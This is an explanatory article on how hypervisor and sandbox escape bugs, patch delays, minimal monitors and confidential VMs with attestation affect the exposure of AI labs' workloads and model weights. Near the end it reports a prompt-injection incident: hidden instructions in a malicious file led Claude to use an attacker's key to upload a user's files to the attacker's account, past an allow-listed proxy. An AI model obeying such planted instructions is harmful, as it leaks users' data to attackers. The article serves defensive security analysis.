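Half a bug a year means one every two years. Cutting the number of bugs to a sixth reduces exposure as much as fixing each one six times as fast, in just under three days. A provider that does both cuts exposure to one thirty-sixth of its original level.

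An operator can change both the repair time and the number of reachable bugs. A tenant has little control over the repair time, but it can reduce the number of reachable bugs by choosing a machine type without nested virtualization or without co-tenants.

The 17 days end when the provider patches its last host. If it patches hosts at a steady pace from the first day, the average host waits about half as long. A lab usually can't tell whether its host will be patched early or late, so it is safer to plan for the full 17 days.

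An exposed day is dangerous only once attackers have had time to write an exploit. If that takes 14 days, only the last three of the 17 exposed days are dangerous, and three bugs a year lead to nine dangerous days. If AI cuts the writing time to half a day, the same bugs lead to 49.5, even though the provider patches as quickly as before. The small host's total rises from 1.5 dangerous days to 8.25. That is still one-sixth of the larger host's total, but the small host now avoids 41.25 dangerous days a year instead of 7.5.

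### How long operators leave bugs open

The repair time can be much longer for labs that run their own sandboxes. *AI Code Sandboxes* examined five sandbox products in May 2026. Firecracker's and Cloud Hypervisor's developers had released each fix on the same day as its advisory, but products built on their software didn't always adopt the new versions. Arrakis, which is built on Cloud Hypervisor, had kept one version for at least 471 days while the developers published 12 newer ones, two of which fixed serious vulnerabilities.

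E2B's default setup for self-hosting still used a Firecracker version without the PCI fix at least 44 days after AWS published the fix. In the model, one bug open for 44 days is almost as bad as three open for 17 days each. But an E2B host that left PCI off, Firecracker's default, had no exposed days from this bug, however old its software was.

Long agent sessions can also delay repairs, because restarting the host during a task may destroy the work. Bhardwaj has kept a Codex task running for about three days. He proposes saving each sandbox's disk regularly so that the operator can restore it on another server, including during planned upgrades. This saves files but not running programs, so the agent must be able to resume from its files.

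### Bugs that only an attacker knows about

The model's count starts when a bug becomes known, but an attacker may have found it earlier. Januscape, for example, was in Linux for about 16 years before Kim published it.

Suppose an attacker finds an escape bug a year before anyone else does. If the provider patches its hosts 17 days after the bug becomes known, the attacker has 382 days to use it. Patching in three days would reduce that to 368 days, a cut of less than 4%. If guests can't reach the faulty code on a host, the attacker can't use the bug there at all.

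This is the best argument for exposing less code, but removing code helps only if the provider happens to remove the part that contains the vulnerability. Turning off nested virtualization, for example, did not protect against ITScape.

A CVE's publication date can also mislead, because the fix may have been public for months. *AI Code Sandboxes* reports that gVisor's developers released fixes for four recent bugs between 165 and 458 days before the bugs received public CVEs. Operators who always installed the latest version were protected during that time, while those who updated only in response to CVEs stayed exposed to anyone who had read the fix and understood it.

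### Does a smaller host need fewer urgent fixes?

*When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) uses ITScape to argue for minimal runtimes, on which a bug may exist that the guest cannot reach. Nanos co-founded the software company NOFire. Bhardwaj also recommends small monitors to new companies, because these monitors have fewer devices to defend and can confine each one separately.

The 2026 record supports this view for features a host leaves out, such as nested virtualization. Shrinking only the monitor helped less, because neither Kim's escapes nor PwnEscape needed a flaw in the monitor.

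A small monitor can also come with risky settings. Arrakis uses a fairly small monitor written in Rust, but *AI Code Sandboxes* checked 14 kernel features that attackers often exploit and found 12 reachable in Arrakis, the most of any product. One of the 12 was KVM, which Arrakis exposes to programs inside the guest. Seven of the 14 were reachable in E2B, which uses Firecracker, and five in gVisor.

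Edera, which sells isolation software based on Xen, argues that making monitors small isn't enough. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* predicts that AI will explore a 50,000-line monitor in hours, compared with months for people, and that operators will be stuck on a "patching treadmill". Edera removes the monitor. Its guests write structured messages into shared memory, and a program on the host reads and answers them.

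Edera's design eliminates the bugs that come from imitating hardware, and the security firm Trail of Bits found no high- or medium-severity flaws in its isolation boundary in 2025. But the host program still has to decode messages from a hostile guest, and Xen still has to handle hypercalls. Edera acknowledges that Xen has had vulnerabilities. Its prediction about AI is also incomplete, because if a model can search a small monitor in hours, the monitor's developers can run that search before every release. Operators would then face more urgent fixes for a while and perhaps fewer afterward, unless new features kept adding bugs.

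### Do the shared kernel and processor keep urgency high?

Kim expects more KVM bugs and advises operators to establish a "sustainable patching process". Such bugs can affect even a cloud that wrote its own monitor. Bhardwaj prefers small monitors but also expects more escapes as AI models improve. Hertogh and colleagues expect more processor leaks.

ITScape is good evidence for Kim's position, because neither a small monitor nor the absence of nested virtualization would have stopped it. It also contradicts the assumption in *AI Code Sandboxes* that a host-kernel bug could let a guest escape from a small virtual machine only if the monitor had a bug too. The study was dated 18 days before Kim disclosed ITScape.

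A shared kernel and processor mean that a host will always need some urgent fixes, but its design affects how many. Two of Kim's three escapes required nested virtualization, so a host without it had fewer urgent bugs even though it ran the same kernel. AWS's isolation engine also limits what a hijacked hypervisor can do, and design explains why L1TF Reloaded stole a guest's key on Google Cloud but not on AWS.

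### Does repair speed matter most?

*AI Code Sandboxes* gives the clearest case for patching quickly. It found that products varied far more in how promptly they updated than the underlying software's developers varied in how fast they issued fixes. Cozystack also prioritized the patch, telling operators to undo their Januscape workaround and upgrade.

The new kernel fixed Januscape, but an operator who turned nested virtualization back on probably became vulnerable to Zapscape, which Kim published a few weeks later. An operator who installed the kernel and left the feature off would have avoided both escapes. Cozystack's advice makes sense for customers who need nested virtualization, but for everyone else, following it removed protection against bugs that nobody had announced yet.

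Speed also depends on suppliers, as Cozystack's users found while they waited for a fixed version of Talos Linux.

Fast patching matters most for bugs that are already public, and an operator with months-old software should probably update it before redesigning anything. Tenants can't make the provider patch faster, but they can choose a machine type.

Some thefts would succeed even if the hypervisor had no bugs. Before the summer's KVM escapes, Anthropic reported that the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor in its products had been dependable, but that its own custom proxy had failed. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and Claude used the key to upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's own address was on the approved list, so neither a smaller host nor a faster hypervisor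 patch would have stopped it.

### Confidential virtual machines and accelerators

A lab can also make an escape less harmful by using a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the host from reading it. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

The lab has to know that it is talking to a real confidential machine before it sends anything secret. A typical sequence is:

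1. The lab encrypts its model weights and keeps the key on a server it trusts.
2. The provider starts the confidential guest.
3. The processor produces a signed report that identifies its firmware and the software the guest started with. This process is called attestation.
4. The lab's key server checks the signature and compares the report with the versions it accepts.
5. If they match, the server sends the key over an encrypted connection, and the guest decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

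For a large model, this protection has to cover the accelerator as well as main memory, because the weights spend most of their time in the accelerator's memory. A confidential accelerator produces its own attestation report, encrypts its communication with the guest and blocks the host from reading its memory. Recent NVIDIA data-center GPUs have a mode that does this.

AWS uses "confidential computing" more broadly, applying it to every Nitro instance because AWS operators can't read customers' data, including data sent to an accelerator. Restricting operators does little against a hostile guest, though. AWS also encrypts memory by default on newer processors, and says instances with SEV-SNP turned on have their own encryption key. A lab worried about a compromised hypervisor should therefore ask for SEV-SNP specifically.

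Confidential machines don't protect availability. An attacker who controls the host can still shut the guest down.

### The patches that confidential machines need

On August 11, 2026, Google Cloud published bulletin GCP-2026-053 about nine CVEs in Intel's TDX firmware, which it rated "High". The bulletin covers every Google confidential virtual machine that relies on TDX. An attacker with full privileges on the host could have bypassed attestation checks, read restricted registers or decrypted the guest's memory.

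A KVM escape can give an attacker those privileges. Google had published its Zapscape bulletin four days earlier. An attacker who could use both sets of flaws on the same server might have escaped from a guest and then decrypted a lab's memory. Google had fixed both sets by the time it published the bulletins, but it doesn't say when it upgraded the TDX firmware, so outsiders can't tell whether both were ever exploitable at the same time.

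Even so, the lab is much safer if an attacker needs two flaws at once. The large, slowly repaired host is exposed on 51 days a year. If its TDX firmware also has a serious public flaw on 17 days a year, and the two sets of days fall at random, both flaws are open on about 51 × 17 ÷ 365 = 2.4 days a year. This estimate ignores private bugs and attackers who save one flaw until they have the other.

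The August bulletin was one of seven that Google issued between February 2024 and August 2026 about flaws that weakened the protection of confidential virtual machines. Two were for TDX and five for SEV-SNP, and four of the seven came in 2026. One covered a flaw that let a malicious hypervisor make the IOMMU write into a guest's supposedly protected memory. Google and Intel also reviewed TDX together and found dozens of vulnerabilities, other bugs and possible improvements, according to SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise*.

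Google installed the fix itself in each of the seven cases, so a lab that uses confidential machines still depends on its provider for patches, and on Intel or AMD. But attestation lets the lab check for some of those patches. After a SEV-SNP flaw in February 2025, Google published the minimum firmware and microcode versions that contained the fix, and customers could compare them with the versions in their guest's attestation report. A lab can set its key server to refuse older versions, so that an unpatched host never receives the key to the weights.
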